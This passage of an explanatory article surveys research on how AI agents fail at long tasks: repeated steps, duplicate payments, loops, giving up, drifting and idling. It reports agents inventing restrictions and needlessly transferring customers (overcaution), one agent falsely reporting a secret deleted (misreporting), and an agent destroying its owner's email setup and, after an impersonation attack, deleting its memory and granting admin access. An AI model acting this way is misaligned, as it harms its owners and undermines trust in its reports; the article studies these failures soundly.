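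In the best-known case, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and set no end point. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, repeated those figures. A later version of the paper by Shapira and colleagues, which links to the raw logs, corrects the duration to about one hour, after which the agents ended the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going.

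The correction matters because a nine-day exchange would suggest that the agents couldn't stop without help, whereas these two ended it themselves. They also used the exchange to design a protocol for coordinating their work, which nobody had asked for, so it wasn't pure repetition. The experiment grew out of a false alarm. An owner had shut down Flux, believing that two agents were stuck in an endless loop, and later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

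Conflicts between people led to more damage. A researcher who didn't own Ash emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing. It eventually proposed resetting its entire email setup, and she confirmed twice when it asked. The reset disabled its email client, which the owner later had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

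Confirmation failed here because Ash asked the researcher, who wanted the email gone and wasn't harmed by the reset. Ash should have asked the owner, who was harmed by it and heard about it afterwards.

A second conflict kept an agent, Ash, from working at all. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them demanded larger and larger amends. Ash deleted names from its memory, agreed to leave the server, and then refused to respond to uninvolved users. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. The researcher's demands had worked only because the owner wasn't in the conversation.

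The most serious conflict was over who the owner was. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the existing channel, Ash detected the impersonation because a user's ID number stays the same when the display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the prompt contained neither the earlier conversation nor any record that Ash had detected the impersonation. There, Ash accepted the researcher as Chris and followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to give the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's standing instructions so that it is present in every channel, but they note that other platforms may not offer such a reliable identifier.

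### Asking too little and asking too much

Several of these agents should have asked someone before acting, most clearly the one that couldn't find the three virtual machines. But a rule to ask whenever in doubt creates a different problem if the user is asleep or busy. Suppose the agent with 80 files to fix stops at 11 pm to ask whether it should also correct spelling, and the owner reads the question at 7 am. The folder is then in the same condition as if the agent had given up eight hours earlier.

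Whether this counts as an early stop depends on the question. If the answer could change how the agent should treat every file, waiting may be right. If the question concerns only file 3, the agent could have noted it and gone on to file 4, so waiting leaves work undone unnecessarily.

OpenClaw lets an agent work without being prompted, through check-ins every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs, but the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study rarely used either to work on their own. They kept asking for detailed instructions, and one agent, Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act on its own. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents can carry out parts of a job but can't reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence and a person should take over.

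*MANTRA* measured one way that agents ask for help too often. In its three customer-service domains, the tool that agents most often called against the rules was the one that transfers a customer to a human. Anand and colleagues counted 224 failed checks in which an agent transferred a request that it should have handled under the manual. Six models attempted each of the 132 tasks five times, so this is about 6 failures per 100 attempts. The rate must be higher among tasks that included such a check, since not every task had one. These transfers don't damage the customer's account, but the customer has to wait and a member of staff has to do the work.

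In these tests, some agents also changed orders without doing the required lookups. Telling agents to ask people more often might prevent some of those changes while causing more needless transfers. The agents could have found many of the missing facts in the database. They need to ask a person for information they can't look up, such as which virtual machines the user meant or whether a piece of mail still matters to its owner.

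Users face the same trade-off when they decide how closely to supervise agents. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and have to fix the mistakes afterwards, or check every output and lose the time savings. She recommends deciding beforehand which tasks to delegate fully, which need a quick review and which should stay with a person.

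Goldman's article also describes an agent that did a job well without asking the user any questions. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, had an agent send his clothes to the dry cleaner. It arranged the collection by email, checked the doorbell camera to confirm the cleaner had come, and told him when it was done. The job was small, the camera gave the agent a way to check the result, and a missed collection would have been easy to fix. Even so, Greenstein told Goldman he probably wouldn't let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept.

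## Repeated steps and runs that do not stop

Agents sometimes repeat a step when they could stop or ask someone. How much this matters depends on the action. If the agent working through 80 files reads file 12 twice, the second reading uses almost none of its budget and changes nothing. If it reads file 12 two hundred times, each reading is still harmless, but the run may use up its budget before it reaches file 13. Even one duplicate payment or email does harm, because it has an effect outside the run. The OpenClaw agent that kept replying to emails it had already answered did this kind of harm, though no error had triggered the repetition.

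Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file is idempotent, and so is setting a customer's status to "active", but sending that customer a welcome message isn't. Deleting a folder is also idempotent, so an idempotent action can still do damage the first time, but repeating it does no further damage.

### A payment sent twice

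Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for €400. It calls the payment tool and the payment service transfers the money, but the confirmation never gets back to the agent. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and returns a timeout error to the model. The model would have received the same error if the request had never reached the payment service. It sends the request again, and the service, which has no way to connect the two requests, transfers another €400.

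An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment, prevents the second transfer. The harness creates the key before the first attempt and attaches it to every attempt. The service stores the key with the result of the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without moving any money, so the agent learns that it has already paid. If the first request was lost, the service has no record of the key and makes the payment. The agent can therefore retry safely without knowing whether the first request went through.

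This works only if the key stays the same between attempts. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. A retry in the next period would get a new key, and so would an email that the model rewords on its second attempt. The service also has to support keys. If it doesn't, the harness can check whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying, for example by looking for the payment in the account's list of transactions. This check can miss a completed action because some systems take a while to show new records.

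Mansoor and colleagues tested these protections in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. In one task, the agent had to set up a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent. An agent that retried calls directly produced duplicate effects in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and the fault level. With checks and keys, it did so in 0% to 20% of runs.

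The researchers instructed the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the higher range doesn't show how often agents send things twice on their own. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six settings, although the researchers claim all six in the paper's summary. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did at least as well as one that checked and then retried if necessary, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

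The invoice task also shows that a test can easily miss this failure. At the highest fault level, the unprotected agent made duplicate entries in 76% of runs, yet the final records met the task's requirements in 96%. A grader that checked only whether the invoice existed would have passed most of the runs with duplicates.

### Errors that don't show what to change

Like timeouts, many other errors leave out information the agent needs. In 2025, three agents in the AI Village, the project in which agents shared a group chat and a Google workspace, tried to open a spreadsheet that another agent had published. The three ran GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude. Google returned a 404 error, which means the requested file doesn't exist. According to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, the agents reported this error about 30 times over nearly an hour, wording it slightly differently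 each time.

The agents believed that Google's publishing feature was broken. More likely, they weren't signed in with the right access. Two of them got into another of the team's spreadsheets after a colleague added them as editors by hand, and they might have tried this sooner if the error had mentioned access. When the team set up a folder for its next project, Gemini hit another 404, and more than 50 messages about it followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, so the counts are approximate. All the agents ran on models that are now old.

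In other cases, another agent has the missing fact. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which one agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the agent supervising it. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in with the wrong format until the task failed.

A mistake in how the model writes its request can have a similar effect. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) describes an agent that tried to scroll down a page by writing "scroll [direction=down]". The software accepted only "scroll [down]", so the page did not move.

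More capable models seem to make better use of the same errors. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and got 23.4% of tasks right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. The weaker models often called similar tools again without getting new information. In an analysis of the causes, models repeated the identical call after an error about 64% of the time.

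### How a failed call invites its own repetition

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that clearer error messages barely help very small models escape loops, because the failed call itself makes a repeat more likely. After a failure, the harness adds the failed call to the prompt word for word, followed by the error. A language model continues the text in its prompt and tends to reproduce strings that already appear there.

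Gumaan measured this in six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The study compared how likely each model was to write a particular faulty call in three situations: before the call was in the prompt (p₀), after it was there with a neutral acknowledgement (p₁), and after it was there with an error message (p₂). The total change then splits into two parts:

log(p₂/p₀) = log(p₁/p₀) + log(p₂/p₁)

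The first part on the right is the effect of having the call in the prompt at all, and the second is the effect of showing that it failed. If models learned from errors as developers hope, the second part would be negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

In simulated office tasks, the presence of the failed call accounted for 83% of the total increase in the chance of a repeat. The error message raised that chance slightly further, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. When three of the models repaired Python programs, the error message made them less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was much smaller than the increase caused by the presence of the code itself. Reducing the error message to a category name made almost no difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls.

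In the office tasks, the probability of the failed call, among four candidate calls, rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three models in 0% to 3%.

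Commercial agents run on far larger models than the six Gumaan tested, and within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects the line as a prediction.

Larger models still repeat failed calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash often made the same call with the same arguments right after it had failed or returned nothing. It repeated at least one call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two sets of questions that required looking up facts. When the search tool returned only its top result, which often left the agent without what it needed, the share rose to 66.9% on one of the sets. Other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

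The same model repeated calls in only 1.9% and 5.9% of tasks when it planned its calls ahead instead of choosing them one by one. This may be because seeing a failed call in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat it, and a model that plans ahead makes fewer choices after seeing a failure. But it also has fewer chances to retry anything, which could also explain the low rates.

### When the record of a step disappears

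Deleting the failed call from the prompt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, the worst result of any option Gumaan tested. The deletion returned the prompt to its earlier state, so a model that always chooses the most likely token would make the same call again. A model that samples with some randomness might choose differently, but nothing in the prompt would steer it away from the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

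Compaction and restarts can also remove the record of steps that succeeded. Suppose the agent with 80 files emails the author of each file it repairs. Its context is compacted halfway through, and the summary includes "begun notifying authors" but no names. The agent can open the files to see which ones it has repaired, but nothing in the folder shows whom it has emailed. Unless it checks its sent mail, some authors will get a second email. A crash without a saved checkpoint, like the one in Osmani's example, would be worse, because the agent would start again from the first file and might email everyone again.

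The evidence for how often this happens is indirect. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found that agents lost track of earlier parts of the run in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 7% with Kimi-K2 and none with Gemini-3-Flash. They report that GPT-OSS-120B forgot which alerts it was investigating and drifted off the task. They don't connect the losses to compaction or count how many finished steps the agents redid.

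### Loops without an exit

Some runs don't stop because nobody wrote a stopping condition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search of agents' source code for loops that could run forever. The search found 68, of which 47 lacked a limit on retries, tool calls or turns in a conversation between agents. One program requested a plan from a model and repeated the request until it could read the answer, so a model that made the same formatting mistake every time would keep it running indefinitely. In an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template, each pass through the loop also lengthened the message history, which makes every further call to the model more expensive. Because the search examined source code, it doesn't show how often runs actually go on forever.

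Users can also forget to say when a task should end. The researcher who set Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages gave them no end point. Even when the user gives a stopping condition, the agent may not recognise that it has met it. For example, an agent asked to find the cause of an outage may name the right cause and then keep running diagnostics, because no tool result indicates that the investigation is complete.

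An agent's decision to stop doesn't always end the run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on joint tests by government institutes, describes an agent that wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls. The agent called the tool for giving up, then repeated both the statement and the call.

### How often agents repeat themselves

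Cemri and colleagues tried to classify every way multi-agent systems fail. Six experts read 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure, which form a taxonomy called MAST. A language model then used these types to label 1,642 traces from seven systems that did coding, mathematics and general tasks. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had identified, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels.

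MAST defines step repetition as needlessly redoing completed steps. It was the most common of the 14 failure types, at 15.7%. Being unaware of termination conditions, which means failing to recognise the criteria that should end the interaction, came third, at 12.4%. The paper calls these figures "prevalence", but they are shares of all failures, not of runs, because the 14 figures add up to 100%.

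The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same percentages, to the decimal, for its own runs with newer models. Two sets of runs are very unlikely to match on all 14 types, so these figures can't count as independent confirmation.

Shahnovsky and Dror instead counted individual actions that were identical to the one just before. They ran two agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. On average, 21% of actions were repeats for the agent that decided one step at a time, and 19% for the agent that first wrote a full plan.

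Some of these repeats were probably useful. Scrolling down twice repeats an action, but the second scroll shows a new part of the page. Some clicks also worked only on the second or third try. But the count misses agents that alternate between the same two pages. The harness also cut long loops short by ending any run in which the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same page. The arithmetic is uncertain too, because the paper's worked example counts two clicks on the same filter as two repetitive actions, although only the second click repeats anything.

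Planning nearly eliminated Gemini-3-Flash's repeated calls, but the web agent with a plan got stuck almost as often as the one without. This may be because the agent with a plan had it in the prompt but still chose one action at a time.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* comes closest to counting wasted calls on a more recent model. It reports that about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated earlier ones, and that most of these duplicates repeated a failed call without correcting it. None of these studies covers the strongest models in use in autumn 2026, so they can't show how often today's best agents repeat themselves.

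### Whether repetition makes a run fail

Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents built on Codex investigated faults in IT systems. Step repetition did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. It appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less often when it failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

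Being unaware of termination conditions did distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Sebin and colleagues report that it was 43% more common in Kimi-K2's failed runs, apparently meaning 43 percentage points. They treat it as a flaw from which agents rarely recover. However, an agent that can't find the answer has no signal to stop, so some of these runs may have continued because they were already failing. The strongest sign of failure across all three models was incorrect verification, where the agent checks its work badly and accepts a wrong result. For Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

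Sebin and colleagues attribute the harmless repetition to the nature of the work, since an engineer dealing with an outage may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Such checks wouldn't be repeated steps in the sense used here, because the service may have changed in the meantime. But this explanation only applies to a live system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* tested the same three models on saved records of each incident, where a repeated query returns the same data, and found no sign that agents repeated queries to analyse the data in a new way. If the 310 runs also used saved records, much of the repetition was probably useless but used too few resources to affect the outcome.

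An agent that only reads records can repeat itself without harming anyone, so these results don't carry over to agents that send money or email. They may not even hold for all work without such risks. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counted only longer loops, in which an agent repeated the same sequence of at least three actions. Fewer trials succeeded when more of them contained such loops (a correlation of −0.69). An agent that repeats a whole sequence has usually made no progress, whereas one that repeats a single query may lose only a few seconds.

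Getting stuck can also lead an agent to abandon the task. In the government institutes' tests, agents repeated themselves less often than they gave up, but repetition often seemed to make them give up. In those cases, the agent's reasoning failed, it made the same call several times, and then it ended the run without finishing the work.

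## How agents leave work unfinished

When an agent abandons a task, it leaves partly finished work in the folder or inbox, much as a crash would, but the trace usually gives more detail about what happened. Agents declare a task impossible, drift to another activity, wait or sleep instead of working, stop because of a restriction nobody imposed, or gradually stop working once the obvious steps are done. Several of these can happen in one run, and each can have more than one cause.

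Sometimes work is left unfinished because the harness ended the run, not because an agent chose to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in one part of the data the harness had ended nearly half of the runs.

Giving up also accounts for a small share of the mistakes agents make in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified roughly 7,000 mistakes, and only 189 (2.7%) were about how the run ended, a group of seven categories that includes "gave up too early." But an agent can make dozens of mistakes in a run and abandon it only once, so the share of runs that agents abandon could be much higher.

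### Declaring the task impossible

An agent that hits an error may tell the user that the task can't be done, even though retrying or trying another approach would have worked. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, call this "strategic defeatism". They gave agents 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a flight-booking system, and made some tool calls fail as they might in real software. Agents often treated temporary faults as permanent. GPT-5 was the most conspicuous example, and wrote fluent explanations of why it couldn't go on.

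The number of tool calls fits that description. GPT-5.1 made an average of 2.55 valid calls per task and completed 19% of the tasks. Gemini-3-Flash, the most successful model, made about 10 calls and completed 55%. Three human volunteers with the same tools and instructions also made about 10 and completed 94%. But Li and colleagues also found agents that skipped necessary checks and rushed to the final action, which lowers the count too, so a low count doesn't prove that an agent gave up. GPT-5.1 made the fewest unwanted changes to the applications of any model, as one would expect of an agent that stops early.

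From April to December 2025, the AI Village project gave 19 models a series of 16 open-ended goals. It began with four agents working two hours each weekday and ended the year with about ten working four or five hours. At first, people could join the agents' group chat and help, but the organisers closed it to them partway through a competition to run the most profitable merchandise store. Tekofsky writes that from July the organisers intervened only to set new goals, or when agents seemed to give up or met technical problems they couldn't get past. The record therefore doesn't show how long the agents would have stayed stuck on their own.

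Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks trying to list a product for its store and, according to AI Digest's history of the project, never listed one. It kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that it was trapped, and published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Claude Opus 4 won the competition with a profit of $126, so the task was possible. Still, Gemini's failure is close to inability, because an agent that can't click the right button can't list a product that way. Gemini also mistook its own misclicks for evidence that the system was broken.

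Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked 1,202 errors in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and 201 errors in web tasks. Agents recovered without outside help from 55% of the desktop errors and 33% of the web errors. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although one recovery took 78. Newer models may recover more often. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 from 44%. An agent that doesn't recover hasn't always given up, since it may never have noticed the mistake.

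### Drifting to another activity

An agent that drifts keeps working, but on something other than its task. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for abandoning their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. In August 2025, the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week. According to AI Digest, o3 spent the whole week scrolling through browser history looking for a spreadsheet.

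A whole group of agents can also drift from its task. During a debate tournament in September, the agents stopped debating and began documenting supposed bugs in their software, despite repeated reminders to return. They later found that 48% of the bugs couldn't be reproduced. Both this account and the previous one rely on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the details may be wrong.

Models that joined late in 2025 did better. GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals to work on spreadsheets, as o3 often had, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Sonnet completed 8 of each.

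The comparison is uneven because o3 had joined in April, while none of these three newer models had joined by mid-November. Each of them therefore had at most about seven weeks of 2025 in which to go wrong. The goals had also changed.

The project also ran only one copy of each model and had no control group, so it can't separate a model's habits from the effects of one copy's history. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come to expect bugs everywhere, as the Village's copy did after recording repeated interface errors in its memory. The agents also influenced each other, as when Gemini's reports of broken software led others to doubt their own computers.

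In 2026 the organisers repeated their first goal, raising money for charity. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to lower interest from people, who had been the main source of donations in 2025. The lower total is therefore poor evidence that agents had become worse at sticking to a goal.

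Some drift persisted in a new form. GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history to see what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, and Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents. That audience was unlikely to donate much, but it is hard to tell whether Opus had lost sight of donors, which would be drift, or was using a poor strategy to attract them.

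### Waiting or sleeping through the work

In the AI Village, GPT-4o kept "falling asleep" in 2025, and Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser, ended up just waiting. Inactivity is harder to judge in jobs that are mostly waiting, such as watching the news for events that could move a market. An agent doing such a job should be inactive most of the time, and fails only if it stays inactive when something is due.

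*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has eight tasks of this kind, which replay real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts in their original order over several simulated weeks. The clock advances only when the agent waits, so a run doesn't take weeks of real time. The simulated world keeps changing whether or not the agent checks it, and many actions lose their value if they are late. One task is to deliver a digest every day, and another is to send an alert about breaking news before the market reacts.

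The researchers compared three ways of waking the agent:

- With the sleep tool, the agent names a length of time, and the harness resumes the run when that time is up.
- With a watcher, the agent writes a small program that keeps checking for something, such as news on a certain subject, and returns control to the model when it finds it.
- With scheduled jobs, which the paper calls "cron" after a common scheduling program, the harness starts the agent at set times for a limited piece of work. The agent can add, change and delete these jobs.

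All three methods allow the agent to wake at any moment it chooses, so none of them forces it to miss a day.

In one run of the daily digest task, a Claude Haiku model with the sleep tool worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. The harness discards old history when the prompt gets too long but always keeps the instruction, so compaction can't explain this failure the way it may explain Summer Yue's deleted mail.

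An agent can wake on time and still not do its work. In another run, an agent on scheduled jobs waited for more comments to be "settled" before notifying the user, and so missed notifications it should have sent. An agent running a Qwen model woke at every scheduled time and did nothing each time.

How agents woke mattered most in two tasks that required a web browser. Agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped entire days, while those on scheduled jobs did much better. The waking method accounted for 31% of the variation in scores on each task. But scheduled jobs weren't the best choice in a forecasting task, where agents on them woke most often and used the extra wake-ups to push their predictions towards a confident yes or no. Many of those predictions were wrong.

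Jin and colleagues also ran each combination of model and waking method three to six times. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same combination were the largest source of variation in scores, ahead of the choice of model and the waking method. Some differences came from single decisions, such as whether to send a particular alert, and others from habits that lasted for much of a run, such as sleeping too long. A user who sees an agent deliver every digest for four weeks therefore can't be confident that the next run will go the same way.

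The Haiku run is an example, so it doesn't show how often such long sleeps happen. The researchers also mostly tested cheaper models because running a stronger one for several simulated weeks would have cost too much.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "idle drift" for when an agent keeps writing coherent assessments and plans but repeatedly chooses to wait. In its simulation, six firms grow, roast and sell coffee for 90 days. The model under test runs one of the roasters and tries to earn as much as possible. The benchmark counts a day as idle if the model's only command is the one that ends the day.

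Claude Haiku 4.5 was idle for an average of 40 of the 90 days. It started out active but stopped partway through, and its sales then stagnated. Kimi K2.6 was idle on four days, and the other five models were never idle. Haiku lost $630 on average, while GPT-5.5, the best performer, made $3,109.

The 40-day figure comes from only three runs, which differed widely (a standard deviation of 22 days). The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum. In a later version of the study with newer models, six of eight earned less at their lowest reasoning setting than at their highest, so Haiku 4.5 might have done better with more reasoning.

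Idle days are also an imperfect measure of abandonment. A day counts as idle even if the roaster had nothing to buy or sell and may have been right to wait. An agent that only checked its stock each morning would have no idle days. A simple program that traded by fixed rules had no idle days but still lost $1,931, about three times as much as Haiku.

### Stopping because of a restriction nobody imposed

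An agent may also wait because it believes a rule forbids it to continue. Waiting is correct if the rule is real. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the agent had made the rule up.

The study tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each covering 60 days of a person's work, housing, insurance and family arrangements. In each world, the agent had to find and deal with 24 problems without being given a list. For example, an insurer might report a premium as unpaid although the bank had already issued a receipt. Some steps needed the user's approval, and some people were unavailable on certain days. Each system went through every world three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts at individual problems. Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

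The researchers set aside 160 of the 2,096 failures because real limits, such as a quota or a missing permission, could alone explain them. A language model proposed a main problem for each of the other 1,936, and human reviewers checked every proposal against the trace. In about 366 of these failures (18.9%), or roughly 11% of all attempts, the main problem was a restriction the agent had imposed on itself. Missing or unconnected information (30.2%) and failure to take or adjust an available action (21.3%) were more common.

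The share varied from 2.4% of Astra's failures to 29.8% of Qwen's. Astra's figure may be too low, since 38.9% of its failures had traces with too little evidence to identify a main problem. Astra also ran in a different harness from the other five systems.

One of Qwen's failures began on day 19, when the simulation rejected its request for a rent review with a message that the evidence didn't match the specified procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On day 24 it reported that it wasn't retrying because no such entry had arrived, but nothing in the rejection message had required one. In the same run, Qwen correctly waited for a daily quota to reset before retrying a different request the next day. A user reading both explanations would have had trouble telling which restriction was real.

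The researchers then tested how strongly such a note affects an agent. They gave Qwen3-Max a false note saying it wasn't allowed to contact someone, although it could ask questions as long as it made no commitments. They did this ten times at one point in each of six worlds. The agent made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note, 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and all 60 when the note was corrected. Where contact really was forbidden, the agent never attempted it. The experiment shows that correcting a single note can be enough to restart the work, but it doesn't show how often agents write false notes, because the researchers wrote this one themselves.

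### Tapering off once the obvious steps are done

The evidence that agents taper off is weaker. Tekofsky observes that even the late-2025 agents often became less effective after they had done the most obvious tasks, but she gives no measurements.

The goal histories include two examples of unfinished work. In October 2025, the agents had to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They spent three days building a website that tells people which benefits they can claim. After Reddit blocked their campaign to promote it, they emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. They spent the last day trying to correct two spaces of indentation in a configuration file. A month earlier, they had designed an experiment on human trust. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never built the different conditions the experiment was supposed to compare.

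In both projects, the agents produced the visible part of the job but got stuck on the part that would have made it useful. They were still trying, and some obstacles were real, such as a login failure that kept them from publishing the corrected file. Both cases therefore involve some tapering off and some inability to do the work.

*OptionWorld* has better figures because it records separately whether an agent noticed a problem and whether it acted. Grok correctly identified 289 problems in time but took no adequate action on 128 of them. In one case, Grok noted a conflict between two supplier records and set itself a reminder to watch it. Given the same records, DeepSeek got confirmation and completed the approved action before the deadline.

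An agent can make more tool calls and still leave work unfinished. Qwen made about 4,500 more calls than Claude Fable but solved almost the same number of problems (206, compared with 208). In about 44% of the extra calls, Qwen only reported a risk or set a reminder to keep watching.

The agents did much better when someone told them what to do next. Some replies to their requests named the field that needed correcting and the source to use. The five systems that shared a harness received 225 such replies that left a follow-up day before the deadline, and they sent an acceptable follow-up in time in every case. Without such guidance, agents could fail to follow up. On day 10 of one run, a Gemini agent tried to ask about two overlapping appointments, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was available by day 15, a week before the deadline, but the agent never asked again.

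A drop in activity doesn't by itself show that an agent has tapered off, because some jobs have more to do at the start. In *CoffeeBench*, all the models were busiest in the first days, when they probably needed to find suppliers and buy stock. Showing that an agent has tapered off requires a list of the steps that remained, and open-ended goals such as reducing poverty have no such list.

### When stopping is right

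An agent shouldn't finish every task it receives. Some instructions leave out a necessary detail or contradict themselves, and some tasks turn out to be harmful only after the agent has started. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can recognise these cases, using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should complete and a version with one change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

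An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions of a task correctly, doing the one it should do and declining the one it should not, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

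An agent that stops too late can do more harm than one that finishes the task or refuses it. One task was to cancel a flight and book another, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller without a flight.

Even a correct decision to stop is of limited use if the agent doesn't tell the user. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent avoided the harmful action but never clearly refused or asked a question. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, since the user learns neither that the work is undone nor what is needed to continue.

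Tool failures may be the hardest cases, because the right response depends on whether the fault is temporary. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, when a critical tool had failed, GPT-5.1 abstained correctly in 95.8% of the tasks whose normal version it had solved, compared with 68.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. In *ComplexMCP*, where some faults were temporary, Gemini completed nearly three times as many tasks as GPT-5.1. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, but a tendency for GPT-5.1 to stop sooner would explain both results. Stopping is right when the tool is really broken, but it leaves the task unfinished when the next call would have worked. If the call only reads data, the agent can retry once with little risk to find out whether the fault has passed.

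## Whether boredom explains abandoned work

When an agent leaves a dull job half done, people sometimes say it got bored. They may mean that the agent behaves like a bored person, that some state inside the model works the way boredom does, or that the agent feels bored. These claims need different evidence.

A trace can show that an agent acted as a bored person might, but not why it did so. An agent that repairs 11 similar files and then starts renaming folders could be bored, but it could also have lost the list of files or believed it was running out of room in its context window.

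A boredom-like state would have to make an agent want to leave a monotonous task that it could continue, as boredom does in people. Boredom usually lifts when the task changes. To show that a model has such a state, researchers would need to find something inside it that grows with monotony, not just with length or difficulty, and that appears before the agent stops. They would also need to show that strengthening or weakening it changes how often the agent stops.

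Neither kind of evidence would show that the agent feels bored, because there is no accepted theory of which systems have experiences. The agent's own words help little, since a model trained on human writing can complain about dull work whether or not it feels anything. We don't need to settle this to explain abandoned work, because if an internal state predicts when an agent will stop, it does so whether or not the agent feels it.

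### Two cases that suggested boredom

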